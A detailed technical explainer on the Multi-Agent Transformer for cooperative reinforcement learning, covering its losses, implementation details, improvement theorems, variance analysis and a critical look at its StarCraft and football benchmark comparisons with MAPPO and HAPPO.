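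The program generates actions in a loop because it must draw west's action before it can draw north's. During an update, all the actions are already stored, so for the decision above the program can feed in the start symbol, "wait" and "drive" together. The mask prevents west's output from using any of the actions and north's output from using north's own action. A single pass returns all three probabilities, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95. Language models use the same technique to learn from existing text.

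In HAPPO, unlike in MAT, each agent's update has to wait for the previous agent's. In *MAT Rebuttal*, Wen and colleagues attribute MAT's faster training with many agents to this difference. The speed-up applies only to the updates, because MAT still generates actions one agent at a time when collecting data.

### The encoder's loss

The encoder learns to predict returns by minimising

L_enc(φ) = 1/(Tn) · Σₜ Σᵢ [ R(oₜ, aₜ) + γ V_φ̄(ôᵢ,ₜ₊₁) − V_φ(ôᵢ,ₜ) ]²

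- φ stands for the encoder's parameters, including those of the output network for values.
- T is the number of time steps in the batch and n the number of agents. The sums run over all time steps t and all agents i.
- R(oₜ, aₜ) is the team's reward at time step t.
- V_φ(ôᵢ,ₜ) is the value that the encoder computes from agent i's encoded observation.
- φ̄ is an older copy of φ that stays fixed for a few rounds of training before the program refreshes it.

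The expression in square brackets is the Bellman error, the difference between the value predicted now and the reward plus the discounted value of the next step. Suppose γ = 0, the team earns 1 point, and the encoder predicts 0.88, 0.93 and 0.90 for west, north and east. The errors are 0.12, 0.07 and 0.10, and the mean of their squares is about 0.0098.

The older copy keeps the target fixed while the network learns to match it. OpenRL's network has no such copy. The library's training code builds on its ordinary PPO routine, which uses values recorded during data collection for the same purpose.

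### One advantage for the whole team

The decoder needs to know whether a joint action turned out better or worse than expected. Wen and colleagues average the agents' values into one team value,

V̂ₜ = 1/n · Σᵢ V(ôᵢ,ₜ)

and use it for generalised advantage estimation, a common way of combining evidence from several time steps:

δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − V̂ₜ

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the surprise at time step t, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the immediate surprise and relies heavily on the critic. Values near 1 give more weight to later rewards, which reduces errors from the critic but makes the estimate noisier.

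With γ = 0, only the immediate surprise remains. The three values above average about 0.903, so the successful crossing has an advantage of 1 − 0.903, or about +0.10.

All agents receive this same advantage. If north and east had both driven and blocked each other, the negative advantage would also have reduced west's probability of waiting, although waiting was harmless. The effect of the other agents' sampled actions averages out over many samples, but single updates remain noisy.

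### The decoder's loss

The decoder minimises the negative of PPO's clipped objective, averaged over agents and time steps:

L_dec(θ) = −1/(Tn) · Σₜ Σᵢ min( rᵢ,ₜ Âₜ, clip(rᵢ,ₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ )

rᵢ,ₜ = π_θ(aᵢ,ₜ | ôₜ, a₁,ₜ, …, aᵢ₋₁,ₜ) / π_old(aᵢ,ₜ | ôₜ, a₁,ₜ, …, aᵢ₋₁,ₜ)

θ stands for the decoder's parameters, ôₜ for all the encoded observations at time step t, and π_old for the policy that collected the data. The ratio rᵢ,ₜ is PPO's ratio for agent i's recorded action, given the recorded actions before it, and ε is the clipping range.

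Suppose ε is 0.05 and an update changes the probabilities at the crossing like this:

| Agent | Recorded action | Old probability | New probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | Wait | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.033 |
| North | Drive | 0.70 | 0.735 | 1.050 |
| East | Wait | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.011 |

North's ratio has reached the limit, while west's and east's can still rise.

MAT clips each agent's ratio separately, so the probability of the joint action can change by more than 5%. Here it rises from 0.399 to about 0.437, a ratio of 1.096. If every ratio reached 1.05, the joint ratio would be 1.16 for three agents and about 3.7 for 27, so keeping ε small matters more in a large team. Wen and colleagues connect these updates to a theorem about how the joint policy steadily improves, but clipping only approximates the theorem's conditions.

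### One loss trains both parts

OpenRL's version adds everything into a single loss:

L = L_dec − c₁H + c₂L_enc

H is the average entropy of the agents' action distributions, and the constants c₁ and c₂ weight the entropy bonus and the value loss.

The decoder uses the encoded observations, and the code lets the gradients of L_dec flow back through them to the encoder. L_dec therefore changes the encoder's parameters too, even though the formula lists only θ. The encoder learns both to predict returns and to supply the information the decoder needs to choose good actions.

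The full procedure looks like this:

```
repeat
    # collect data
    for each time step
        ô, V = encoder(o)
        list = [start symbol]
        for i = 1 to n
            p = decoder(list, ô) at slot i
            draw action aᵢ from p
            store the probability of aᵢ
            append aᵢ to list
        send (a₁, …, aₙ) to the environment
        store o, a, V and the reward R

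    # judge the joint actions
    compute Â for each time step from R and the mean of V

    # update the network
    for several passes over the stored data
        ô, V = encoder(o)
        p₁, …, pₙ = decoder([start symbol, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁], ô)
        r = new probabilities / stored probabilities
        change φ and θ to reduce L
```

Readers can easily misread how the program orders the agents. One reviewer of the paper described the agents as shuffled at every iteration and inferred that position codes might not be needed, and Wen and colleagues agreed with that inference. OpenRL's code includes a helper function named "_shuffle_agent_grid", but it returns the agents in their original order, so anyone reusing the code would need to check the decision order directly rather than rely on the name.

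### Network size and settings

MAT is tiny compared with language models. For StarCraft, Wen and colleagues use one encoder block, one decoder block and a single attention head, with vectors of length 64. If an observation has 100 numbers and there are 10 possible actions, the layers that OpenRL's version actually uses have about 84,000 parameters, roughly 48,000 of them in the decoder.

All agents share the same parameters, so a larger team barely changes the size of the network, and only the agent IDs in the observations get longer. A trained MAT cannot take extra agents without modification, because its input layer only accepts observations of a fixed length.

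In the StarCraft experiments, 32 copies of the game run side by side for 100 time steps each, which gives 3,200 joint decisions per batch. The discount factor is 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.0005. The clipping range ε is as low as 0.05, compared with PPO's typical 0.2.

### MAT does not remember earlier time steps

At each time step, the decoder restarts from the start symbol, and the encoder receives only the current joint observation. OpenRL's functions accept a memory state that other policies in the library can use, but MAT neither uses nor returns one.

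This does no harm if the joint observation contains everything relevant, as it does at the crossing. In a larger warehouse, a fourth robot might leave the view of all three robots just before reaching the same junction, and MAT would have no record that the robot had been there. StarCraft units also have a limited sight range, so even their combined observations can miss an enemy that one of them saw a moment earlier.

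The paper's theory needs the same assumption. Wen and colleagues first described their problem as a Dec-POMDP, in which part of the state may be hidden. According to *MAT Rebuttal*, they changed the description to a Markov game after a reviewer pointed out that the results they relied on hold only for Markov games.

A designer can add a short memory by including the last few observations in each agent's input. This makes the input longer, and the agent still has no access to older observations.

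### What the actors in MAT-Dec can see

Wen and colleagues also built MAT-Dec, a variant for decentralised execution, for a fairer comparison with methods such as MAPPO. It keeps MAT's encoder as a critic and replaces the decoder with a separate actor for each agent. PKU-MARL's program offers the two versions as the options "mat" and "mat_dec".

In OpenRL's code, each actor is a small network whose only input is its own agent's original observation oᵢ. An actor that used the encoded observation ôᵢ would need a central controller, because ôᵢ can contain information from the whole team. An optional setting makes all agents share one actor, which can then distinguish two agents with the same view only by their agent numbers.

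| | MAT | MAT-Dec |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's input | All observations | All observations |
| Input for agent i's action | Encoded observations and earlier actions | Agent i's own observation |
| Random choices within a time step | Linked | Independent |
| Policy parameters | Shared by all agents | Separate, or shared as an option |
| What trains the encoder | Value loss and policy loss | Value loss only |
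| Needed while the system runs | Central controller | One actor per agent |

Whether MAT-Dec is decentralised in practice depends on the environment. If a simulator includes every robot's position in each agent's observation, each actor receives all of those positions as input.

MAT-Dec removes both the earlier agents' actions and the other agents' observations. If MAT scores higher, either difference could explain it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sequential generation. A cleaner test would give parallel action heads the same encoded observations that MAT's decoder uses.

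OpenRL's program is also not a fair measure of MAT-Dec's speed, because it runs the encoder for every decision and goes through the agents one by one, even though MAT-Dec's actors need neither the encoder nor one another's actions.

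## Is the team guaranteed to improve with each update?

Wen and colleagues claim a monotonic improvement guarantee for MAT, meaning that the team's expected return never falls from one update to the next. An idealised version of MAT has this guarantee, but the implementation researchers run does not, because it relies on clipped updates, sampled data and a learned critic. Even if the return never falls, the team can stop improving well short of the best joint action.

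### The advantage decomposition theorem

The claim of guaranteed improvement starts from an identity that splits the advantage of a joint action into one part per agent. Kuba and colleagues used this identity to build HAPPO.

Put the agents in any order. Let Qₘ(o, a₁, …, aₘ) be the expected return if the first m agents take these actions, the remaining agents draw theirs from the current policy, and the whole team follows that policy afterwards. With m = 0, no action is fixed and Q₀ is simply V(o). With m = n, Qₙ is Q(o, a). The conditional advantage of agent m is

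Aₘ = Qₘ(o, a₁, …, aₘ) − Qₘ₋₁(o, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

This is the change in expected return due to agent m's action, given what the earlier agents chose. The theorem is

A(o, a) = A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ

To prove it, write out the right-hand side:

(Q₁ − V) + (Q₂ − Q₁) + (Q₃ − Q₂) + … + (Qₙ − Qₙ₋₁)

Each of Q₁ to Qₙ₋₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, as in any telescoping sum. This leaves Qₙ − V, which is the definition of A(o, a). The proof requires no assumptions about the reward or the policy, so the theorem holds for both parallel heads and sequential policies, and for every order of the agents.

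Take the partly trained MAT at the crossing, with the probabilities invented earlier. It gets a robot through 90.3% of the time, so V = 0.903 if we ignore future rewards. Suppose west waits, but north and east both drive and block each other:

| Agent | Action | Expected reward after this choice | Conditional advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | Waits | 0.935 | +0.032 |
| North | Drives | 0.950 | +0.015 |
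| East | Drives | 0 | −0.950 |

The three parts add up to −0.903, the advantage of the joint action. West and north each slightly improved the team's prospects, and east's choice alone caused the loss.

### Fifty options instead of 9,765,625

An agent's conditional advantages average to zero over its own policy, so it has at least one action whose advantage is zero or more. If each agent in turn picks such an action, knowing the earlier picks, the sum of their advantages cannot be negative. The team can therefore find a joint action at least as good as its average behaviour without comparing whole joint actions.

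Wen and colleagues conclude that the search grows with the sum of the action sets' sizes rather than their product. With ten agents and five actions each, the search covers 10 × 5 = 50 options instead of all 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions.

This count leaves out the work of computing the conditional advantages. For a single action of the first agent, Q₁ is an average over the 5⁹ = 1,953,125 ways the other nine agents might act. The work of an exact calculation would again grow with the product of the agents' action counts, so learning methods estimate the average from samples.

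Bhattacharya, Badyal and colleagues (2020), in *Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP*, achieve this saving with a planning method that uses simulations instead of a trained critic. Up to ten robots repair a network of 32 locations, with about 10⁷ joint actions. The planner starts from a simple base policy and improves one robot's choice at a time. It simulates each of that robot's options while keeping the earlier robots' improved choices fixed and letting the later robots follow the base policy. With C options for each of m robots, it tries Cm options per time step instead of Cᵐ.

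The resulting policy, in its exact form, is never worse than the base policy. It performed nearly as well as a search over all joint actions when there were few robots. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds when the robots cannot always share their choices and beliefs.

### A better joint action is not always the best one

The two-agent game in which Zhao and colleagues expect MAT to fail shows how large the difference can be. Their paper describes the danger in words but doesn't include the arithmetic below, which applies the decomposition theorem to the game's payoffs. Each pair lists agent 1's action first.

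If both agents start by choosing A or B with equal probability, the expected reward is 0.25, and the advantages are:

| Joint action | Payoff | Agent 1's part | Agent 2's part | Joint advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 1 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| (A, B) | 0 | +0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| (B, A) | −100 | −0.25 | −100 | −100.25 |
| (B, B) | 100 | −0.25 | +100 | +99.75 |

Option B looks slightly bad to agent 1 because agent 2 still replies to it at random. If each agent greedily takes its best option, agent 1 picks A, agent 2 replies with A, and the team's reward rises from 0.25 to 1. The theorem guarantees this improvement, but the team has missed a reward of 100.

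The next round depends on agent 2's reply to B. If the update has also changed that reply from random to B, choosing B now yields 100, so agent 1 switches to B and the team reaches the optimum. But if agent 1 no longer chooses B at all, a program that learns from samples collects no data about the reply to B, and the team stays at (A, A).

Small updates make this trap easier to avoid. With MAT's StarCraft setting of ε = 0.05, suppose one round moves every probability from 0.5 to the edge of the clipping range. Agent 1 then chooses B with probability 0.475, and when it does, agent 2 also chooses B with probability 0.525. The expected value of B is now 0.525 × 100 − 0.475 × 100 = 5, while that of A is about 0.5, so the next update raises the probability that agent 1 chooses B.

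The trap is more serious if agent 2 usually answers B with A at the start. If it does so 90% of the time, B is worth −80, and agent 1 may stop choosing B before agent 2 has learned a better reply.

### What Kuba and colleagues proved for HAPPO

Another problem with separate policies is that two changes that each help on their own can do harm together. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, two agents each draw a number from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. Agent 1 can increase the expected reward by raising its mean, and agent 2 can do so by lowering its own.

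The size limit in the example lets each mean move by up to 1. If both agents move at the same time, the means become 0.75 and −0.75 and the expected reward drops to −0.56. If agent 1 moves first and agent 2 accounts for the change, agent 2 raises its mean to 1.25 and the expected reward increases to 0.94.

HAPPO applies this idea to whole policies. In the exact version of the algorithm, the program knows the advantage of every joint action in every state. It draws a random order, and each agent in turn picks the new policy that maximises

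Lₘ − C·Dₘ

- Lₘ is agent m's expected conditional advantage when the agents before it follow their new policies, added up over the states that the old joint policy visits, with later states discounted.
- Dₘ is the largest change to agent m's policy in any state. Kuba and colleagues measure the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
- C = 4γ·max|A| / (1 − γ)² sets the weight of the penalty.

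Kuba and colleagues prove that the new return is at least the old return plus the sum of these expressions over all agents. An agent can contribute zero by keeping its old policy, so its best option contributes at least zero, and the return cannot fall when every agent picks its best option.

The penalty makes the exact algorithm's updates extremely small. With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, C is 39,600. Suppose the first agent to update has two equally likely actions, with advantages of +1 and −1 in every state. The best update raises the probability of the good action from 50% to only about 50.13%.

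For practical use, Kuba and colleagues replaced the penalty with either PPO's clipping, which gives HAPPO, or a limit on the average KL divergence, which gives HATRPO. HATRPO did better than HAPPO on almost all of their simulated robot tasks. They attribute this to HATRPO being closer to the exact algorithm.

They also prove that if every order of the agents has a fixed, non-zero chance of being drawn, the exact algorithm's joint policies can only settle at Nash equilibria, where no agent can raise the return by changing its policy alone. In the game above, (A, A) is a Nash equilibrium for separate policies because the reward falls to −100 if agent 1 alone switches to B, and to 0 if agent 2 alone switches.

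### One decision-maker taking n small steps

Wen and colleagues argue that the return should rise as if the agents followed HAPPO's sequential updates, because each agent's probability ratio in MAT depends on the earlier agents' actions. They do not prove a new theorem for MAT. The analogy is loose because each agent in HAPPO responds to the *updated* policies of the agents before it, while in MAT all the ratios change at the same time and the recorded earlier actions come from the old policy.

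A firmer argument treats the team as one decision-maker. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides each time step into n small steps. At the crossing, the decision-maker starts in situation o. When west waits, the situation becomes (o, wait), and when north drives, it becomes (o, wait, drive). The choices fully determine these intermediate situations, which bring no reward. The environment changes and gives a reward only after east has chosen.

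Each small step has a discount factor of γ^(1/n), so n of them discount as much as one ordinary time step. Every reward now arrives n − 1 small steps later, which multiplies the return of every policy by γ^((n−1)/n), or 0.932 for three robots and γ = 0.9. Because this factor is the same for every policy, their ranking does not change. (The published theorem gives the exponent the opposite sign, which makes no difference to the ranking.) Ye and colleagues conclude that any proof that a single-agent algorithm is optimal still holds when the algorithm controls a fully observed team in this way.

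The same view supports an improvement guarantee for an exact version of MAT. HAPPO's theorem extends an older single-agent theorem, which averages advantages over the situations that the old policy visits. In the small-step problem, the earlier agents' actions are part of the situation, so taking them from the old policy is correct. However, the penalty is even stronger, because the small steps bring the discount factor closer to 1. With ten agents and γ = 0.99, C grows about a hundredfold if the largest advantage stays the same.

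### Can the team get stuck at a Nash equilibrium?

Zhao and colleagues object that sequential updates are guaranteed to reach only a Nash equilibrium, which may be a poor one. They cite Kuba and colleagues' theorem, among other results, but that theorem is about separate policies. In a sequential policy, agent 2 can respond differently depending on whether agent 1 chooses A or B, and this changes which joint policies are equilibria.

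Suppose agent 1 always chooses A, and agent 2 responds with A whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 does worse if it alone switches to B. Agent 2 gains nothing by changing how it responds to B, because agent 1 never chooses B. These policies are still a Nash equilibrium, so the objection seems to hold for sequential policies too.

But it depends on B having a probability of exactly zero. Kuba and colleagues' proof assumes that every action keeps some minimum probability, say 0.001. Agent 1 then chooses B once in a thousand times. Agent 2 raises the expected reward by about 0.2 when it changes its usual reply to B from A to B. B is then worth 99.8 to agent 1, so agent 1 also switches to B, and the poor equilibrium disappears.

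The same minimum does not solve the problem for separate policies in this game. Agent 2 has to choose without knowing whether agent 1 has picked A or B. The team earns about 0.90 if agent 2 mostly chooses A and about 0.10 if it mostly chooses B, so agent 2 stays with A.

The point holds beyond this game. In a single-agent problem, a policy is optimal if no change to its choice in any one situation would improve it. Exact updates of a sequential policy can therefore converge only to the best joint policy that the minimum probabilities allow, as long as every intermediate situation keeps occurring. The Nash limit does not apply to sequential policies under the conditions of the theorem behind it.

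Other proofs reach similar conclusions:

- *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that policy-gradient training converges to an optimal joint policy if each agent's policy depends on all the earlier actions, and if every combination of state and earlier actions keeps occurring. When agents see only some of the earlier actions, the general result is a Nash equilibrium. The proof needs very small steps. With ten agents, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the step size can be at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁸.
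- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a version of PPO with a KL penalty in place of clipping. Apart from estimation errors, the gap to the best return shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. This bound applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds, so it does not promise that each update is an improvement.
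- Ding and colleagues prove that a few links between agents, as in their three-agent example, are enough for an optimal joint policy if the links match the way the agents' actions interact. Their algorithm with this guarantee stores its values in tables, not in a neural network.

All of this depends on the team continuing to try the actions it needs to learn about. In the bound from Zhao, Yang and colleagues, estimation errors count for more when the current policy rarely does what the best policy would do. If agent 1 chooses B one time in a thousand in the two-agent game, the relevant coefficient is √1000, about 32, and it grows without limit as B becomes rarer.

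Ye and colleagues prove that in some tasks, separate policies trained by gradient descent converge to a suboptimal joint action from a whole region of starting values. In their example, two agents earn 10 if both choose action 0, 5 if both choose action 1 and 1 if both choose action 2, but lose 30 if their actions differ. Suppose both always choose action 1, and each then moves 10% of its probability to action 0. The expected reward falls from 5 to −1.25. Each agent would have to move more than 93% for the team to gain, so small steps lead back to action 1.

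### Every agent learns from the whole team's advantage

Zhao and colleagues also object to how MAT assigns credit. Its loss gives every agent the joint advantage instead of its own conditional advantage, so a failure also counts against agents whose choices helped.

The decomposition theorem shows why this error averages out over many samples. Once agent m has chosen, the joint advantage averaged over everything the later agents might do is A₁ + … + Aₘ. The earlier agents' terms were fixed before agent m chose, so they are the same for all its options and cancel out of the average gradient, leaving only Aₘ. Without clipping, MAT's loss therefore pushes each agent in the same average direction as its own conditional advantage would.

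The drawback is that the joint advantage is a noisy signal. In the two-agent game, it is either −100.25 or +99.75 when agent 1 chooses B. The average is −0.25, as it should be, but it would take about 160,000 samples of B for the typical error of the average to shrink to 0.25. With a normal batch, the direction of agent 1's update is almost random. If both agents begin with equal probabilities, the unlucky start that Zhao and colleagues describe, with (B, A), is as likely as a lucky one with (B, B).

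Clipping can turn some of this noise into a real error. Suppose earlier steps on the same batch have raised agent 1's probability of B beyond the upper limit. Samples of (B, B) then no longer raise it, while samples of (B, A) still lower it, so their effects don't balance.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that MAT's critic estimates the team's value from the observations alone, although later agents also base their choices on earlier agents' actions. This mismatch also adds noise without changing the average direction of an unclipped update. Ye and colleagues avoid it by giving the earlier actions to both the policy and the critic.

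### Why noise grows faster in HAPPO

HAPPO has a different source of noise. When agent m updates its policy, the agents before it have already changed theirs, but the data still come from the old policies. HAPPO corrects for this by multiplying the joint advantage by the ratio of new to old probability of each earlier agent's recorded action.

The product can become very large or very small, so a few samples can dominate the update. Suppose 16 agents have already updated, each raising one action's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowering the other's to 0.4. If a recorded joint action contains only actions that became more likely, its weight for the seventeenth agent is 1.2¹⁶, or about 18. If it contains only actions that became less likely, its weight is 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.03.

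Le and Ta (2026) analyse this effect in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*. In their example, an even number of agents each choose 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if at least half choose 1 and −1 otherwise. Each agent is initially equally likely to choose either number. After one round of updates, the average weight under the new policies is at least 1.5^(m−1)/2 for the m-th agent in the order, which is about 328 for the seventeenth. This average determines Le and Ta's upper limit on the variance of the advantage estimate, so the limit grows exponentially with the agent's position.

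They also measured the variance in HAPPO on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, scaling the advantages so that the first agent's had a variance of 1. For later agents, the variance peaked at around 10 for a walking robot with six agents, around 100 for a four-legged robot with eight, and over a million for a humanoid with 17. Not all of these updates were harmful, and HAPPO updates the agents in a random order, which spreads the noisy updates among them.

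Le and Ta address this by capping the product at 1, which stops the variance from growing with the number of agents but slightly biases the estimate. They prove that an exact version still converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. To their knowledge, it is an open question whether such methods can reach the best joint policy with independent agents.

MAT does not need the product to correct the old data, because agent 2 learns a separate reply to each of agent 1's actions. The best reply to B is B whether agent 1 chooses B 50% or 60% of the time. In HAPPO, agent 2 has one set of probabilities for all of agent 1's actions, so its best policy depends on how often agent 1 now chooses each of them.

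Le and Ta make this argument for MAT without measuring its variance, but it follows from MAT's loss. Every agent uses the same joint advantage, so on Le and Ta's scale the variance would be 1 at every position in the order. The joint advantage still becomes noisier in larger teams, but its variance is only the sum of the variances of the agents' conditional advantages. These are uncorrelated because each one averages to zero whatever the earlier agents chose.

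### From exact theorems to a trained network

The improvement theorems assume exact advantages and a penalty on the largest policy change across all situations. MAT estimates advantages from a limited batch, and its clipping applies only to the recorded actions. The network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update based on one crossing can also change the robots' behaviour at another crossing that is not in the batch.

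Errors in the critic can also push the policy toward worse actions. Suppose two joint actions have true values of 0.9 and 0.8, but the critic's value for the situation that follows the worse action is 0.2 too high. With γ = 0.99 and an estimate that looks only one step ahead, the worse action appears worth almost 1.0, and the update makes it more likely. Collecting more samples of the same kind would not correct this error.

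Wen and colleagues add that MAT is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium only if the order of the agents changes every round. OpenRL's version keeps the order fixed. The proofs of optimality also require full observation, but StarCraft units can lose sight of an enemy.

Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative in which the agents share a learned summary and then choose their actions in parallel, but it has no stronger guarantee. They acknowledge that even single-agent PPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy when it trains a deep network.

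Ye and colleagues tested whether sequential choice helps teams escape from traps in practice. They trained a sequential version of PPO on a one-step game in which two agents earn 8 if both choose action 1, lose 12 if only one does, and earn 0 if neither does. The sequential version learned to earn 8 every time, while MAPPO settled on the joint actions worth 0. In a harder test that combined ten such games, the sequential version found the best solution, but MAPPO, HAPPO and four value-based methods did not.

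They also designed a StarCraft battle with a similar trap. Three units face five enemies, one of which explodes and damages everything around it. The team can prevent the explosion only if all three units attack that enemy together instead of a nearer, weaker one. A unit that switches target alone does not stop the explosion and slows the attack on the weaker enemy. The sequential version escaped this trap after about four million time steps, and MAPPO never did. Because the critic in Ye and colleagues' method also receives the earlier actions, these results do not show that MAT would have escaped too.

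## Does it outperform parallel action heads in benchmark tests?

MAT generally scored higher than MAPPO in its original 2022 tests. Later tests by another group had mixed results. MAT did better than MAPPO in a simulated warehouse, but worse on simulated robots and in several other settings. The methods compared in these tests differ in much more than how the team chooses its actions. In a football experiment that changed little else, giving agents their teammates' choices did not clearly change the share of games won.

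### The original tests

Wen and colleagues compared MAT with several methods, including MAPPO, HAPPO and MAT-Dec, the variant that keeps MAT's encoder as a critic but gives each agent its own actor. In the StarCraft battles of SMAC, the score is the percentage of battles won:

| Battle | MAT | MAT-Dec | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z: 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 98.8 | 93.8 | 88.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z: 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 96.5 | 85.3 | 84.3 |
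| 5m_vs_6m: 5 marines against 6 | 90.6 | 83.1 | 88.2 |
| 25m: 25 marines against 25 | 100 | 86.9 | 100 |

MAT's win rate is 10.4 percentage points higher than MAPPO's in the first scenario and 12.2 points higher in the second. Its 2.4-point lead in the third could be chance. Researchers often evaluate a StarCraft team on 32 battles at a time, so one battle can change the win rate by about 3 points. Both methods won every battle in the fourth scenario, so that result doesn't show which is better.

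The other original tests used Multi-Agent MuJoCo, Google Research Football and a pair of simulated robot hands that handle objects together. Wen and colleagues report that MAT outperformed MAPPO and HAPPO on these benchmarks with less data.

The researchers also tested whether a trained MAT could adapt to new tasks. They trained it on a set of StarCraft battles, then continued training on unfamiliar battles with only a small amount of new data. Battles differ in the number of units and therefore in the length of the observations, so a program has to convert the observations to a common format, for instance by padding them with zeros, before one network can play them all. The researchers put MAPPO through the same procedure.

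With 10% of the new examples, MAT won 71.2% of its games in 27m_vs_30m, a battle of 27 marines against 30, while MAPPO won 26.8%. In 5m_vs_6m, MAPPO won 21.9% and MAT won 18.8%, a difference equal to one battle in 32. Both were still far below the roughly 90% they reach on this battle after full training, so neither had adapted well. Wen and colleagues call MAT an excellent few-shot learner, whatever the number of agents. Of these two results, only the one from the larger battle supports that claim.

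### What else differs between MAT and MAPPO

The scores would show the benefit of sequential choice if nothing else separated the two methods. But they differ in at least three ways:

- MAT's policy receives the observations of all agents while the system runs. A MAPPO agent acts on its own observation.
- MAT processes its inputs with a Transformer, which it trains with both the value loss and the policy loss. MAPPO normally uses simpler networks and keeps the policy and the critic apart.
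- MAT generates the actions one after another, whereas MAPPO chooses them in parallel.

The extra observations could matter a lot in StarCraft, where units have a limited sight range. Suppose an enemy approaches from the left and only the leftmost marine can see it. MAT's controller can turn the other marines towards the enemy immediately, while a MAPPO marine can't respond until it sees the enemy itself. A central controller with parallel heads could turn the marines just as early.

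MAT-Dec only partly separates these effects. In 6h_vs_8z, it scores 5.4 points above MAPPO and 5.0 below MAT, so about half of MAT's lead over MAPPO might come from the Transformer critic, and the other half from central information, linked choices or both. In 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MAT-Dec scores only 1.0 point above MAPPO and 11.2 below MAT.

The battle with 25 marines shows why such subtractions can mislead. MAPPO, like MAT-Dec, works without central control, and it won every battle, so decentralised, parallel choice was good enough for a perfect score. MAT-Dec's win rate was 13.1 percentage points lower than MAT's, so it must have had some other weakness, for example in its critic, its actors or its training settings.

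A conclusive test would need four versions of one network, trained in the same way:

| | Parallel choice | Sequential choice |
|---|---|---|
| Own observation only | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| All observations | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Comparing version 3 with version 4 would measure what sequential choice adds for a central controller. MAT corresponds to version 4 and MAPPO roughly to version 1, so the usual comparison between them changes both of the table's factors at once.

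### How strong was the MAPPO baseline?

A method's lead also depends on how well its competitor was trained. Wen and colleagues report that MAPPO won 72.5% of its games in 3s5z, a battle with three stalkers and five zealots on each side. Fu and colleagues tested three PPO policies with parallel action heads on the same battle, and the best of them won 96.9%. Their scores are medians over six training runs:

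| Battle | MAPPO in MAT's tests | Shared policy with agent numbers | Shared policy without agent numbers | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 72.5 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 80.4 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 88.2 | 89.1 | 35.3 | 44.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 88.4 | 88.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.3 | 84.4 | 42.3 | 37.8 |

In 3s5z, the size of any advantage depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A team that won every game would be only 3.1 points ahead of the policy with agent numbers, but 27.5 points ahead of the MAPPO result in MAT's tests. Missing agent numbers probably don't explain the low MAPPO score, because Wen and colleagues say they supplied these numbers to the comparison methods, and the policy without them still won 95.2%. A shorter training period or a few failed runs would be more plausible causes.

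In the other three battles, the first two columns agree to within a point, so an unusually weak baseline doesn't explain MAT's leads of 10.4 and 12.2 points. The 12.2-point lead is less certain because the policy with agent numbers had a standard deviation of 34.0 across its six runs in 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Some runs must have done far worse than the median, and another six could easily have produced a different figure.

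The table also shows that adding an agent number to the input of a parallel policy raised the win rate in 5m_vs_6m by 53.8 points, while replacing MAPPO with MAT raised it by only 2.4. Giving each agent a separate network reduced the win rate in 6h_vs_8z to 11.4%, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the larger number of parameters. A difference in win rate between sequential and parallel policies can therefore easily come from such details rather than from how the actions are generated.

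SMAC also leaves little room for improvement. The parallel policy with agent numbers had a median win rate of 100% in four of the ten battles that Fu and colleagues report, including "corridor", in which six zealots face 24 enemies.

### A football test that changes less

The experiment in which Fu and colleagues added other agents' actions to HAPPO's inputs is a more direct test, because the extended version keeps HAPPO's ordinary networks and its training method. The shares of games won, again as medians over six runs, were:

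| Football scenario | HAPPO | HAPPO with teammates' actions |
|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | 95.1 | 94.9 |
| Easy counter-attack | 54.1 | 60.5 |
| Hard counter-attack | 29.2 | 16.7 |
| Corner kick | 35.4 | 39.1 |
| Pass and shoot | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 98.7 | 97.7 |

The extended version of HAPPO did better than plain HAPPO in three scenarios and worse in three. Its average win rate across all six was 67.3%, compared with 67.7% for plain HAPPO. Fu and colleagues count the extended version as equal or better in five scenarios and conclude that sequential choice can improve HAPPO's performance, but these results give little support for an improvement.

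They do not rule one out either. In the two counter-attacks and the corner kick, the standard deviations across runs are between 35.9 and 43.9 points. With six runs and a standard deviation of 40, the typical error of an average is 40/√6, or about 16 points, which is larger than the differences of 4 to 13 points. In the other three scenarios, both versions win more than 93% of the time, so there is little room for improvement.

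An advantage of this test is that both versions receive nearly the same information about the game. The observations list the positions of all the players and the ball, so an agent that sees a teammate's action learns mainly what that teammate has chosen to do. In StarCraft, by contrast, the action could also reveal an enemy that only the teammate can see.

The test still uses a simple sequential policy. The network receives the earlier actions as extra numbers and has no attention to help relate each action to the right player. HAPPO also trains a separate policy for each agent, so each network learns from less data than MAT's shared one. Results for MAT could differ.

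### MAT-Dec on other cooperative tasks

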